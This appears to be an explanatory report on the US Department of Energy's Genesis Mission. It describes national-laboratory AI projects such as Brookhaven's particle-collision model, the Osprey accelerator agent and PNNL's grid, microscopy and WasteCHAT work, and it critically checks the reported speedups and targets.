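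Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* lists 13 of the first teams. The critical minerals team divides its work among several laboratories. Pacific Northwest is extending its simulation of the world economy and environment to cover minerals from the mine to the factory, while other laboratories are building several kinds of AI model of the same supply chain. The team will use the Pacific Northwest simulation as a common benchmark so the laboratories can compare their models directly.

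### Brookhaven's model of particle collisions

In *FM4NPP*, Park, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Brookhaven's foundation model on 11 million simulated collisions between protons, not on the collider's own records. This contradicts a researcher's statement, reported by Zhang, that the model had used 300 petabytes of collider data.

Iowa State University's *Professors Rosati and Dean Awarded DOE Genesis Mission Grant for AI Research* puts the data from high-energy nuclear collisions at more than 300 petabytes and describes a new project to train a model on them. The simulated dataset is also far smaller than that. Each collision produces several hundred to several thousand points, each with an energy and three coordinates. With 1,000 points per collision and 16 bytes per point, the training data would come to about 176 gigabytes, less than a millionth of 300 petabytes. The larger figure probably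 refers to the archive that a later model will use.

The simulation models the main tracking chamber of sPHENIX, a detector at the collider. The chamber works like a three-dimensional camera with about 160,000 channels. A particle crossing it leaves a trail of points, and physicists have to work out which points belong to the same trail, which is difficult when many particles cross at once.

The team first trained the model without giving it any correct trails. They ordered the points roughly from the centre of the collision outwards. For each point, the model predicted the positions of the nearest points farther out, and its error was the squared distance between the predicted and real positions. The team did not use points closer to the centre as targets, because the model might already have received them as input and could have copied the answer. To predict well, the model had to learn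 regularities in how particles travel.

The researchers then froze the model and trained small add-ons, called adapters, for three tasks. They compared the results with those of other AI models, some of which they had to modify for this detector.

| Job | Measure | Brookhaven model | Best other AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tracks | Share of true tracks found | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| Finding tracks | Share of reported tracks that were correct | 93.1% | 75.1% |
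| Identifying particles | Share of points labelled correctly | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Spotting unwanted signals | Share of points labelled correctly | 97.1% | 96.5% |

An adapter without the foundation model found only 78% of the tracks, so most of the benefit came from the first stage of training. The team also compared the model with sPHENIX's standard software, using only the long, energetic tracks that software was designed for. The model found 99.6% of them, and the standard software found 94.6%.

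The results are strong, but they all come from simulated collisions. A real detector has dead channels and other faults that a simulation may not reproduce. The team also chose proton collisions because they leave relatively few points. The collider was built mainly to smash heavy nuclei together, which produces much more crowded images. Park and colleagues left open whether the method would work on those.

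The evidence on scaling is mixed as well. The team trained six models with between 340,000 and 188 million parameters. The error fell steadily as the models grew, then levelled off at the largest one. The largest model may have needed more data, or the error may have been approaching its lowest possible value, a question the team left for later work. The team tested the effect of more data on only one model, which had 5.3 million parameters and was still improving when trained on all 11 million collisions. These results support Gil's case for giving the project more data more strongly than they support building a much larger model.

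Physicists still have to design the simulation, provide the correct answers used to train the adapters, and check the model against real measurements. The model sorts the points in each collision into tracks, which physicists then interpret.

### Berkeley's assistant for accelerator operators

Accelerators and X-ray light sources make up half of the Office of Science's user facilities. Berkeley's Advanced Light Source sends electrons around a ring to produce the ultraviolet light and X-rays that hundreds of experiments use every year. Its control system has hundreds of thousands of variables, and an operator investigating a problem must first find the right ones.

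The Multi-Office particle Accelerator Team (MOAT) is developing Osprey, the control-room agent software, to help with this. In a demonstration video described in Berkeley Lab's *The Multi-Office Particle Accelerator Team*, an operator types "Show me beam position correlations from sector 4 today". Osprey then:

1. identifies the variables that record the beam's position in that sector,
2. fetches the day's readings from the archive,
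3. writes and runs a program to analyse them, and
4. shows the operator the result.

The software uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to interpret the request and write the program. It can also operate the machine. An earlier version prepared and ran a multistage physics experiment at the Advanced Light Source, the first time a system based on a language model had done so at this type of light source. Berkeley Lab says it set up the experiment 100 times faster than people could alone.

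The claim of a 100-fold speedup has broadened as others have repeated it. Berkeley applied it to preparing one experiment. Fermilab applies it to "specific tasks", and the Department of Energy promises that operators' queries in general will be more than 100 times faster once Osprey is fully deployed. Only Berkeley's claim describes a particular measured result, and it covers only the preparation, not the experiment's measurements.

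Engineers still choose the goal and are responsible for the machine. How closely they should supervise the software depends on what it is allowed to do. A working group on Genesis agents proposed four levels of autonomy, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Agents at the lowest level, which might search papers or explore data, need little more than a log of their actions, a spending limit and a list of permitted tools. Agents at the highest level control instruments and should follow fixed procedures, with as few permissions as possible, independent monitoring and an emergency stop. Osprey could be at the lowest or highest level, depending on whether an operator asks it for a graph or for a change to the beam. The levels are recommendations, and a facility could still set its own.

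Osprey began as one researcher's prototype. The Department of Energy says the software now runs at eight facilities and seven laboratories are developing it together. Fermilab, which offers a small test accelerator for trials, still describes MOAT's systems as at an early stage. The number of installations doesn't show how often operators use Osprey or whether the accelerators break down less. Those would be better measures for the next stage, when the team plans to extend Osprey to accelerator design and digital twins.

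### Princeton's digital twin of a fusion device

The Princeton laboratory's main experiment, NSTX-U, is a compact type of tokamak, a machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma hot enough for fusion. The laboratory plans to build a detailed digital twin of NSTX-U through STELLAR-AI. Researchers could test a control strategy or an experiment on the twin before risking it on the machine, according to Innovation News Network's *PPPL’s STELLAR-AI project fast-tracks fusion energy research with AI supercomputing*.

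The twin must reproduce the state of the plasma, much of which researchers can't measure directly. Instruments around the machine record quantities such as light and magnetic fields, from which researchers must infer the temperature and density inside. Several plasma states may fit the same readings.

Churchill, Anandkumar and colleagues, in *A Vision for Simulation-based, Multi-fidelity Digital Twins in Fusion Energy*, proposed a way to do this, called simulation-based inference. Researchers simulate many possible plasmas and calculate what the instruments would show for each. They then train an AI model to work backwards from the readings to the likely states. The method rests on Bayes' rule:

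*P(state | readings) ∝ P(readings | state) × P(state)*

Suppose two states seem equally likely before an experiment. A pattern of readings appears in 60% of simulations of the first state and 20% of simulations of the second. If the instruments show that pattern, the probability of the first state is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. A real plasma has far more than two possible states, and repeating the calculation from scratch would be too slow during an experiment. A trained model can quickly give an approximate answer with an estimate of its uncertainty, so operators can see when the twin is unreliable.

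The AI would therefore use instrument readings and simulation results to estimate the state of the plasma and predict how it would respond to a change. People would still propose the changes, decide which to try on the real machine and set its safety limits.

Princeton had no measured result for the NSTX-U twin in early 2026. Nuclear News' *NSTX-U magnet bundle is delivered to PPPL and prepared for installation* reported that the machine's magnet bundle, a vital part, had arrived but that staff still had to install it. Researchers can build much of the twin from old data and simulations, but they need new experiments to test whether its predictions are right.

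### A weapons test vehicle designed with AI

Much of the weapons laboratories' Genesis work is secret, but the NNSA has publicised Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle with instruments that measure the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience in flight. Sandia developed it with Los Alamos, Livermore and the NNSA's Kansas City plant. Aerospace Testing International described it as a technology demonstrator that the NNSA does not intend to put into production.

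Engineers used AI to improve the vehicle's structure and heat resistance before they 3D-printed the body in a nickel-chromium-iron alloy, according to UNDEF's *Inteligencia artificial, impresión 3D y supercomputadoras en el desarrollo*, a republished article. Livermore used AI to optimise the payload. The Venado and El Capitan supercomputers supported the design. In this kind of design work, software typically proposes a shape, estimates the stresses and temperatures, and adjusts the shape to reduce them. The NNSA has not publicly identified the AI models or their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much the AI contributed beyond what ordinary optimisation software can do.

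People inspected the vehicle, ran the flights and recovered it for study. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA introduces AI flight test vehicle* (2026) reported two successful tests in May at an army range in Utah, in which the vehicle fell from 32,000 feet. The prototype Sandia displayed publicly is 11 feet tall, but Aerospace Testing International published a photograph of a balloon carrying a scaled-down version. An object dropped from 32,000 feet would reach only about 440 metres a second, even without air resistance. Such a drop might be a reasonable test for a bomb released from an aircraft, but a long-range missile's warhead enters the atmosphere at several kilometres a second and gets far hotter.

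The published speeds also differ. The NNSA reported a sevenfold speedup, while Aerospace Testing International reported that the whole project took five months instead of the usual two years or so, which is roughly five times faster. The NNSA may have counted fewer stages or used a different baseline. Either gain would be impressive for a test vehicle, but a production weapon would also have to go through much more testing and approval.

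Other plans for the weapons laboratories are closer to ordinary office or laboratory work. At Los Alamos, giant X-ray machines film mock weapon materials as they implode. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* described a planned system that would help schedule such experiments, adjust them as they run and check the instruments. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, told the magazine that nobody was proposing to let AI launch a nuclear attack, and that he was more worried people would treat AI as an oracle when assessing a real or possible attack.

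### What coordination added

Much of this work began before Genesis. Brookhaven paid for its collision model from its own research fund, and the team published the paper three months before Trump signed the order. By 2024, Princeton had a digital twin of a tokamak, developed with Nvidia and described in *AI-Machine Learning-Enabled Tokamak Digital Twin* (Tang, Feibush and colleagues, 2024). StellFoundry, another part of STELLAR-AI, designs twisted fusion devices known as stellarators and already had money from DOE's SciDAC programme.

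The weapons laboratories also had a head start. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Meet URSA* (2026) describes a group of agents, developed in the laboratory's own AI programme, that suggest hypotheses, plan experiments, run simulations and analyse the results. Researchers from Livermore, Sandia and Los Alamos were already working together on similar software in October 2025, when *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues, 2025) presented a system for designing fusion experiments.

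For Brookhaven, Genesis is mainly a chance to expand work it had already begun. The laboratory's slides in *Treasure Connections* (2026) describe plans to scale up the model under the mission, and MIT's *GENESIS Phase I Proposal* would extend it to other kinds of detector and collider. Dunlop (2025) had already proposed, in *Preparing QCD Data for Foundation Models*, that Brookhaven and four other laboratories work together to prepare data for such models. He submitted the proposal ten weeks before the executive order, in response to a call linked to AmSC.

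MOAT is the clearest case of new joint work. "Usually each of our labs would develop our own standalone prototype," Thorsten Hellert, who created Osprey, told Fermilab. He credited Genesis with pushing accelerator specialists to change that habit. Sharing the software should save the laboratories from solving the same problem seven times, and a fault found at one can be fixed for all. However, a serious mistake in the shared code could affect several accelerators.

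The working group on agents proposed a good test of such sharing, which is whether another team can use the software "without private handholding". Osprey's eight installations suggest that it is getting close to passing, although its developers may still be helping with each one. Brookhaven's model also does fairly well, because the team released its code and data publicly.

The laboratory scientists quoted in public are mostly enthusiastic, but many work on Genesis projects and spoke through their employers' press offices or during an official visit. Scott Godwin of Pacific Northwest was more cautious. He told GovCIO Media & Research that the question was "how you move fast without compromising trust". Alex Jentsch, a physicist at Brookhaven's collider, told Zhang that the laboratory was "definitely all in". He said Genesis had helped his colleagues try less obvious uses of AI, which scientists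 often avoid because they can lose time and hurt their careers if an unfamiliar approach fails.

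## Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's projects

The nonprofit Battelle operates Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in Richland, Washington, for DOE's Office of Science. According to its *Genesis Mission* page, PNNL co-leads the mission's models team, provides ModCon's deputy director, Court Corley, and leads the work to connect commercial clouds to AmSC. On 17 February 2026, five days after DOE published its challenges, PNNL (2026) described three of its projects in detail: a network of automated biology laboratories, an AI model for grid operators, and microscopes that choose their own measurements of nuclear materials. Most of this was still planned, but one machine was already in place, and one project had a baseline and a target that outsiders can check.

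PNNL called the mission a "monumental expansion" of its 2024 collaboration with Microsoft to find energy materials. In that collaboration, Microsoft's software narrowed about 32 million candidate battery materials to 18, and PNNL's chemists made and tested one of them. The laboratory work took months, compared with days for the computer search. Two of the three February projects, OPAL and ACMAS, are meant to speed up such work.

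### OPAL and the microbes that live without oxygen

The Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories (OPAL) links four national laboratories, and PNNL leads part of it. The platform is meant to let scientists use the robots, instruments and data of all four as if they belonged to one laboratory.

PNNL's main equipment for this work is the Anaerobic Microbial Phenotyping Platform, or AMP2, at the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory, a user facility on its campus. Anaerobic microbes grow without oxygen, and industry uses them to make chemicals, fuels and materials. A phenotype is what an organism does, such as how fast it grows, as opposed to the genes it carries. Oxygen harms or kills many anaerobes, so people usually handle them through gloves in a sealed chamber, which is slow. A robot can work in the same conditions day and night.

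In a typical experiment on such a platform, robots place a microbe in many small wells, each with different nutrients, acidity or temperature. Instruments measure the microbe's growth and the chemicals it produces. Software then compares the wells and chooses the next set of conditions. PNNL described AMP2 as newly commissioned in February, so this part of OPAL was a working system. The laboratory did not say how many experiments AMP2 can run in a day or report any discoveries made with it.

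Two smaller projects on PNNL's list of foundational AI awards would make such equipment easier to use. One uses language models to turn written laboratory procedures into instructions for robots. This is hard because an instruction such as "incubate overnight" leaves out the exact time and temperature a robot needs. The other combines robotics, decision-making software and plug-and-play connections in a toolbox for several fields. The description of a third award, on the quantum behaviour of atomic nuclei in molecules, doesn't mention AI.

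#### Joining data from different instruments

A mass spectrometer sorts molecules or their fragments by mass and records them as a row of peaks, while a DNA sequencer produces long strings of letters. Both records may come from the same microbe, but a biologist can't compare them directly. Chris Oehmen, a technical lead for the project, wants researchers to be able to ask a question using mass spectrometry data and get the answer in terms of genes.

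The models for this come from a related ModCon project called FAMOUS. PNNL plans to build one language model for DNA from mixed communities of microbes and another for mass spectrometry, then "cross train" them with its partners' models. PNNL doesn't describe the method, but a common one is to analyze the same samples with both DNA sequencing and mass spectrometry and have each model turn its data into a list of numbers. Training adjusts the models until the two lists from one sample are close together and lists from different samples are far apart. A scientist with mass spectrometry peaks from a new sample can then look up the gene sequences whose lists are closest to the list for those peaks.

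The result is a likely match that someone still has to confirm. A microbe can carry a gene without using it, and neighbouring microbes can change what it does. For instance, some soil bacteria take nitrogen from the air only if other species use up the oxygen around them. A West Virginia University project that PNNL joined in July 2026 is meant to predict this group behaviour from the microbes' genes.

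#### Growth that is fast and stable

Oehmen's example of a better experiment is a search for conditions in which a microbe grows fast and keeps growing fast when the conditions change a little. Suppose recipe A lets a microbe double once an hour at exactly the right temperature, but only 0.6 times an hour when the tank is a degree off. Recipe B gives 0.8 and 0.7. If the tank is off target half the time, A averages 0.8 and B averages 0.75, so A looks better. A scientist who also wants stability could score each recipe as

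*score = average growth − λ × variation*

where the variation is the typical distance from the average (0.2 for A and 0.05 for B) and λ sets how much stability matters. With λ = 1, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.7, so the software would choose B. With any λ below one third it would choose A. Someone still has to decide how much growth to give up.

Oehmen said that a researcher working alone can optimise for only one condition, which is a little unfair to older methods, since statisticians have for decades designed experiments with several goals. AMP2 could still help a great deal by testing many more combinations, and the combined data might explain why one recipe is more stable than another. PNNL expects the approach to speed up the manufacture of hard-to-make speciality chemicals, and perhaps the recovery of critical minerals from seawater, but neither benefit has been shown yet.

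### A model for grid operators

The National Laboratory of the Rockies leads the grid project, with Argonne and Oak Ridge as co-leads. Six more laboratories support them, including PNNL as a core technical contributor. The laboratories plan to build a national AI platform that advises grid operators in real time and keeps learning as the grid changes.

The team will train its model on public and proprietary records from grid control systems, past disturbances and stress tests. It must first prepare and combine the data, which PNNL says total more than 200 terabytes. The team then plans to release a large "physics-informed" foundation model.

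Training a physics-informed model penalises predictions that break physical laws as well as those that disagree with the records. If the model predicts 500 megawatts flowing into a substation and 480 flowing out, and no customers or losses there account for the difference, the missing 20 megawatts count as an error. This helps most with rare events, because they have few records but still obey physical laws. It doesn't teach the model how people or markets will behave in an emergency.

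Marcelo Elizondo, one of PNNL's technical leads, said operators can have as little as three hours for important decisions, such as when they review data for the electricity market. In a day-ahead market, for example, power companies offer electricity for the next day, and the operator has to choose which plants to run without overloading any power lines. Faster analysis could improve such decisions even when the deadline stays the same. If, hypothetically, one detailed check takes six minutes, an engineer can do 30 in three hours. An AI model that takes a second per case could screen 1,800 cases in the first half hour and leave time for 25 detailed checks on the worst ones.

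Once the model is trained, grid operators will test how well it supports planning, forecasting and decisions. They are well suited to this because they know which advice would be useless in a control room. A good test would be to replay past emergencies and compare the model's advice with what the operators did. The team would have to keep those emergencies out of the training data, or the model might have memorized them. But serious disturbances are rare, so excluding them would remove examples the model needs to learn from.

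In February all this was a plan, and Elizondo said "We're hoping" when he described the benefits. PNNL and the National Laboratory of the Rockies had already spent several years working together on the National Transmission Planning Study. The researchers expect the new tools to make similar studies considerably faster.

#### Split-second disturbances

In July 2026, Elizondo and his colleague Xiaoli Duan won a Phase I award for SwiftFlow-EMT, a related tool that simulates electromagnetic transients, which are very fast changes in voltage and current. Engineers increasingly need to study these transients before they connect solar farms, batteries and large data centres to the grid, because the electronics that connect them can react within thousandths of a second.

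The simulations are slow because they advance in tiny steps. At 50 millionths of a second per step, simulating ten seconds of grid behaviour takes 200,000 steps. A conventional study might use steps of about four thousandths of a second and need only about 2,500.

SwiftFlow-EMT would use a fast AI model to screen many cases and pick out those that need the full simulation. The AI model would simulate all of a small network but only the area of interest in a large one, with a simpler conventional simulation handling the rest. The tool would also include a planning copilot like the one in DOE's March call. The first phase covers a small model for a few chosen uses. The team aims for technology readiness level 4 out of 9, which means the system works in a laboratory, and leaves larger models to a possible second phase.

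PNNL also joined two university projects on long-term grid planning. In the Arizona State project, AI would choose a few representative futures from thousands, and the team aims to cut computing time by 60% without lowering the quality of the results. The team plans to work with grid operators, including PJM, which covers much of the eastern United States.

PNNL also said it was developing AI to speed up environmental permitting, in its introduction to the Department of Energy's November 2025 launch announcement, but it gave no target or result.

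### ACMAS and its twelvefold promise

PNNL leads Autonomous Characterization of Materials Across Scales (ACMAS), which is part of the NNSA's long effort to modernise the nuclear stockpile. The laboratory grew out of Manhattan Project work on uranium and plutonium, and it has continued to study both.

The NNSA wants faster and more efficient ways to manufacture weapon materials. Before it can use a new method, scientists have to prove that the material it produces behaves like the old material. Two pieces of a uranium alloy with the same chemical composition can differ in the size of their crystal grains or in the impurities between the grains, and these differences can affect strength and corrosion. Scientists look for them with a scanning electron microscope, which moves a narrow beam of electrons across a surface and builds an image from the signals that come back.

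PNNL is designing AI agents to run these microscopes. The system will image a large sample, analyse the image, decide which data to collect next and repeat the process with little or no human help. The choice of where to look matters because a detailed scan of everything would take far too long. Take a sample one centimetre square and a microscope that records a million points a second:

- Scanning the whole surface in steps of 10 nanometres would take a million million points, or more than 11 days.
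- A coarse scan in steps of one micrometre would take 100 seconds.
- If the software then picked 100 interesting areas, each 50 micrometres across, and scanned them in 10-nanometre steps, that would take about 42 minutes.

The second approach is nearly 400 times faster than scanning everything. Human operators also choose which areas to scan, so the gain over a skilled person would be much smaller and would come mostly from software that can work all night. The coarse scan could also miss a small defect, and the software would then never scan that area closely. Scanning some areas at random would help researchers estimate how often this happens.

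Aaron Luttman, the senior adviser to ACMAS, gave the only baseline and target among the three February projects. He said the team had been able to process fewer than 10 samples of one of its most important uranium alloys in the previous three years, and should be analysing 10 every three months by the end of the project. At that rate, it would analyse 120 in three years, more than 12 times as many as before.

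A twelvefold gain would be very useful, but Luttman also said the stockpile work needs "orders-of-magnitude" faster speeds. The plural implies at least a hundredfold gain, since one order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If the old figure was just under 10, a hundredfold gain would mean nearly 1,000 samples in three years, or about 80 every three months. The target of 120 would be a hundredfold gain only if the team had processed a single sample in the earlier period. Luttman may have meant the microscope work alone, which could speed up much more than the output of finished samples.

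The time staff spend cutting, polishing and mounting each radioactive sample under strict safety rules limits the speedup. If they handle one sample at a time, then under Amdahl's law the automated steps must have taken at least 92% of the original time for the whole process to become 12 times faster, and at least 99% for it to become 100 times faster. Preparing several samples at once would relax this limit. It's also unclear from Luttman's wording whether the microscopes caused the low number. A shortage of samples, money or approved laboratory space, which AI wouldn't fix, could have had the same effect.

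*Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on AI and autonomous characterisation, found that AI's most notable successes in materials science have been in predicting new materials and making them. Characterisation, which ACMAS is meant to automate, comes between the two and checks idealised models against real samples. PNNL has some experience with such automation. Its AI-guided microscopy platform, AutoEM, won an R&D 100 award, an annual prize for new technologies (PNNL, 2024). The February release doesn't mention AutoEM, so it is unclear how much ACMAS draws on it.

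### The other ModCon seed projects

PNNL contributes to six of ModCon's first projects, which the consortium calls seed projects. Three of them are FAMOUS, the grid model, and the critical minerals project that uses PNNL's economic simulation as a benchmark. The other three concern computing itself. PNNL describes all six as planned work.

The microelectronics project would help scientists who need special chips but can't design them. For example, a large detector may produce more data than a laboratory can store, so a chip beside the detector has to filter the data immediately. PNNL has software called SODA that generates hardware designs from programs, and is now building AI agents to guide scientists through chip design.

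In the quantum project, researchers use language models and other generative AI to look for new quantum algorithms. Many known algorithms give a quadratic speed-up, which for example lets a search through a million unsorted entries take roughly a thousand steps. The team wants algorithms whose speed-up grows exponentially with the size of the problem. An AI system can propose many candidates, but most will probably be wrong, so PNNL is also working on ways to verify them.

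The sixth project uses AI to rewrite scientific software. The AI would learn from the old code, compiler records and speed measurements of systems such as NWChem, a program that calculates the behaviour of molecules. It would then write versions that run well on modern graphics processors. PNNL's plan includes verification because code with a small mistake in a formula can still run and give a believable but wrong answer.

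### The awards of July 2026 and after

DOE's July awards greatly broadened PNNL's role in the mission. On 22 July, PNNL (2026) announced 42 Phase I awards, 16 for projects it leads and 26 for projects it joined. By mid-November, PNNL listed 45 Phase I and three Phase II projects, about a sixth of the mission's 297. The true number is probably a little higher, because DOE's Office of Science names PNNL as a partner in two projects, STITCH and WISE, that are missing from PNNL's list.

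PNNL does not give dollar amounts for individual projects in either document, so the list doesn't show which are the largest. As in December, selection only started negotiations, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026).

The table gives the 16 projects that PNNL leads. All the entries in the last column are goals.

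| Subject | What the team plans | Goal or test in Phase I |
|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Faster simulation of split-second disturbances | A model that works in the laboratory |
| Nuclear waste | WasteCHAT, which answers questions from Hanford's records | Answers in minutes, not days |
| Molten salt reactors | AI that corrects drifting sensors in hot salt | Reliable readings in near real time |
| Uranium mining | Digital twin of wells that dissolve uranium underground | Better pumping plans for a real mine |
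| Geothermal energy | Fast model of cracks in hot rock | 100 times faster by month six, 1,000 times by month nine |
| Shale gas | Agents that help control underground fractures | Less interference between wells |
| Fuel cells | Digital twin of a key manufacturing step | Prediction errors below 15% |
| Turbines and batteries | AI that designs the shapes fluids flow through | Improved designs for several components |
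| Algae | Digital twin of a growing pond | Problems diagnosed within 24 hours, not 25 days |
| Water supply | Agents that run watershed models | Better forecasts than without agents |
| Seasonal forecasts | AI that corrects a climate model's starting conditions | Better forecasts than a standard correction gives |
| Clouds | AI model of how turbulence affects droplets | More accurate droplet sizes |
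| Neutrino physics | AI on chips beside a detector | Automatic selection of events as they happen |
| Quantum sensors | Agent that tunes very sensitive amplifiers | Success on different devices at several institutions |
| Microelectronics | AI design of devices that combine proteins and thin materials | Shorter design cycles |
| Genesis platform | PORTUS, which adapts workflows to different computers | Faster than default schedules |

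In PNNL's summaries, only the algae, geothermal and fuel cell projects have definite numerical goals for Phase I. Several others have a baseline to beat, such as an existing forecast or the same workflow without agents, which makes them easier to judge than most of DOE's national challenges. PNNL describes Phase I as a chance to test rigorously whether AI speeds up research or improves predictions. The projects last about nine months, so even a team that started on the day of the announcement would finish in late April 2027.

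#### Two projects with clear tests

Algae could provide fertiliser, animal feed and building materials, but outdoor ponds are hard to manage. Too much dissolved oxygen can cut photosynthesis by up to 37%, and contamination can destroy a culture with little warning. PNNL's digital twin must diagnose a fall in productivity within a day, reduce the error of seven-day growth forecasts by at least 30% compared with an existing model, and adapt to a new strain with less than 72 hours of data. The team will first test the twin against these targets on historical data excluded from its training. If it passes at month six, the team will repeat the tests in an indoor pond simulator by month nine.

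This is a good design, because it has a named baseline, a date and a point at which the team can stop. The project's best-known number will probably be its promised 15% cut in production costs, but that number is weaker because the team will calculate it with a cost model. It would remain an estimate even if the twin passed all three tests.

The geothermal project concerns systems in which engineers pump water through cracks in hot rock. They can't see the cracks, so they infer them from seismic and electrical measurements. Simulating one possible crack network and the resulting signals takes about 500 node-hours, equivalent to running 500 of a supercomputer's nodes for an hour. PNNL wants an AI model that does this in a second on one graphics processor. To save computing time, it will train the model on a few detailed simulations and many rough ones, and use software to select the simulations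 that would most reduce the model's uncertainty.

The promised thousandfold speed-up doesn't include the computing time needed for training. If the team needed 100 detailed simulations to train the fast model, it would use 50,000 node-hours before the model produced its first result. That is worthwhile for an operator who needs thousands of results during drilling, but not for a researcher who needs only a few dozen.

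#### Hanford's records

Hanford, the former plutonium production site near Richland, has large underground tanks of radioactive waste. Information about their contents is spread across decades of measurements and reports, and many of the people who understand those records are retiring. WasteCHAT is meant to let engineers ask questions about the records in ordinary language.

The software searches the records for relevant passages. A language model then writes an answer from them, with citations that the engineer can check. This method, known as retrieval-augmented generation, makes the model less likely to invent an answer, but the answer can still be wrong if the search finds an old measurement of a tank whose contents have since changed. PNNL therefore plans to label each record with its date, tank and sample origin, and to have experts check the labels. The team will then add safety analysis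 reports, where a wrong answer could do more harm.

PNNL joined three other projects on the chemistry of nuclear waste. Savannah River leads two of them, including one on turning waste into glass. Small test melters often behave differently from full-size ones because heat and fluids move differently in a larger tank. The researchers hope AI can predict those differences from chemistry, physics and past operating data. Both Savannah River projects rely on Nvidia's software, which adds to the mission's dependence on the company.

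#### A warning about the platform

The PORTUS team writes in its project summary that the Genesis Mission will "rise or fall" on whether scientists can run AI workflows across a changing mix of supercomputers and clouds. With today's tools, the team expects scientists will have to adapt each workflow by hand or accept programs that run about ten times slower than they should.

The team's solution is to break workflows into small recurring patterns, such as one program producing data that another consumes. An AI model learns to predict how fast each pattern runs on different machines. A coding agent then uses those predictions to rewrite a new workflow for whatever computers are available. The team has an incentive to stress the problem because it wants funding to solve it, but its account fits the known difficulty of moving programs between the computing centres.

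#### Clouds and water

The July awards shifted the balance of PNNL's Genesis work toward predicting water supplies. The February release had concentrated on biology, the grid and nuclear materials. In August, DOE's Office of Science listed 26 projects in its biological and environmental programme that had won awards for predicting water supplies. PNNL takes part in 14 of them and leads three. This reflects the laboratory's long experience in atmospheric science more than any new direction.

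DOE cares about water because hydroelectric dams need it to generate power and many other power plants need it for cooling. Eight of PNNL's 14 projects deal with clouds, and a main difficulty there is predicting when rain will start. Droplets first grow as water vapour condenses on them. Turbulence makes some grow larger than others, and the larger ones fall faster, collide with small ones and become rain. Many weather models leave out part of turbulence's effect, so they predict drizzle too late. According to a Columbia University project that PNNL joined, turbulence can make rain up to seven times more intense.

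PNNL's cloud project, EARL, will train an AI model on very detailed simulations of droplets and insert it into a larger weather model. Agents will propose, run and score versions of the AI model under human supervision. The team also wants the agents to help explain why a version fails, which is sensible because a version can match the simulated clouds and still make the weather model unstable.

Another project, led by the company Planette Analytics, has the boldest target. The company wants to beat the best operational forecasts of large storm systems by at least 50%, one to six weeks ahead. A gain of that size would be valuable to reservoir managers, but current forecasts at that range have so little skill that they might still be unreliable after a 50% improvement.

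#### The three larger projects

PNNL takes part in three Phase II projects but leads none. These projects were probably among the 12 that DOE selected on 8 October, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

The University of California, Irvine, leads MAESTRO, which extends the work on geothermal energy. A language model will coordinate specialised agents that predict how cracks grow, estimate earthquake risk and advise operators. The team plans to use data from 20 geothermal sites and hopes to shorten commercial development by up to 35%. Kevin Rosso heads both PNNL's part of MAESTRO and the lab's smaller geothermal project, so a fast model from the smaller project could be useful in MAESTRO.

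MOAT-Core continues the work on Osprey, the software for particle accelerator operators. The collaboration began as a ModCon seed project in the autumn of 2025, without PNNL. By the time of the Phase II summary, nearly a dozen accelerators were using Osprey, up from the eight facilities DOE had reported earlier. Osprey is the most advanced working system in PNNL's Phase II portfolio, though other laboratories built it. The new money is for the planned extension to accelerator design and making the software easier to reuse.

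Argonne leads the third project, AI4HPC, which develops AI tools for updating old scientific software. To test the tools, researchers will do each task with and without them under the same conditions, then compare how often they finish, how much human help they need, how long the work takes and what it costs. They will also check whether the new code gives scientifically correct results. NWChem is one of the programs they will use.

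## Darío Gil's American Enterprise Institute talk and the goal of doubling research productivity

Darío Gil made his case for the mission at the American Enterprise Institute on 24 or 25 February 2026, less than two weeks after DOE published its 26 challenges. The main account of the talk, Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), gives the day as Tuesday in the text and Wednesday in a photo caption.

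Gil's boldest prediction was that AI could make scientific research a hundred times faster. Broadband Breakfast paraphrased this, so it isn't clear whether he meant whole projects or only some of the steps. He also said, "For the first time ever we can imagine an internet of science", in which one AI system connects companies, universities and the national laboratories. He called the result the world's most complex and capable scientific instrument. AAU, an association of leading research universities, quoted a more careful version in which the platform would be that instrument "when realized".

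The plan Gil described starts with simulations, for which the laboratories already have some of the world's best computers. He wants to train AI models on the results so that they can predict outcomes much sooner. He probably meant surrogate models, which he described in a June interview with Nuwer (2026), *Darío Gil*, although Broadband Breakfast calls them large language models.

AI agents would then handle the whole research process, from reading the literature and forming hypotheses to designing experiments, running simulations and analysing the results. "This five years ago was science fiction," Gil said. Broadband Breakfast's account doesn't mention carrying out physical experiments, which is often the slowest step. Gil did include experiments when he spoke to Nuwer, and said the laboratories were already demonstrating such closed loops alongside robots.

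### Companies, universities and China

Gil said that research at this speed would depend on the AI supercomputers of the largest technology companies, which is consistent with his letter to DOE's staff. In June he added that the new AI machines should complement DOE's high-precision simulation computers, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). Agents would connect these computers with one another and, eventually, with quantum computers.

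At the institute, Gil said universities should teach science and engineering students to use AI in their research. This is a narrower role than the one he described to Congress in December. Zhang reported that he called universities "a pillar" of the mission in that testimony and wanted more students trained in both computing and a physical science, with periods of work at the national laboratories. Universities also hold much of the data the platform needs, so the mission would lose a lot if it treated them mainly as places to train students.

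Gil said the United States had to move quickly to compete with China. He said AI was "moving faster than people think", but officials like him still had to win over many organisations before they could expand its use. In December he had told the House Science Committee that a rival who adopted AI first would be "1,000x better", not 10% better. This is a poor argument because it equates the speed of one AI model with that of a whole country's research. Girishankar and Borges of CSIS make a better case for urgency by pointing out that China already matches or leads the United States in some areas, including advanced research facilities and battery chemistry.

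Gil also said he expected progress in fusion and quantum computing to win over people who worry about the risks of AI. He thought young scientists who had grown up with AI tools would change the general view. In June, at an event held by Amazon Web Services, one of the mission's suppliers, he said the industry had done a poor job of "telling the AI story" and should explain what problems it wanted to solve.

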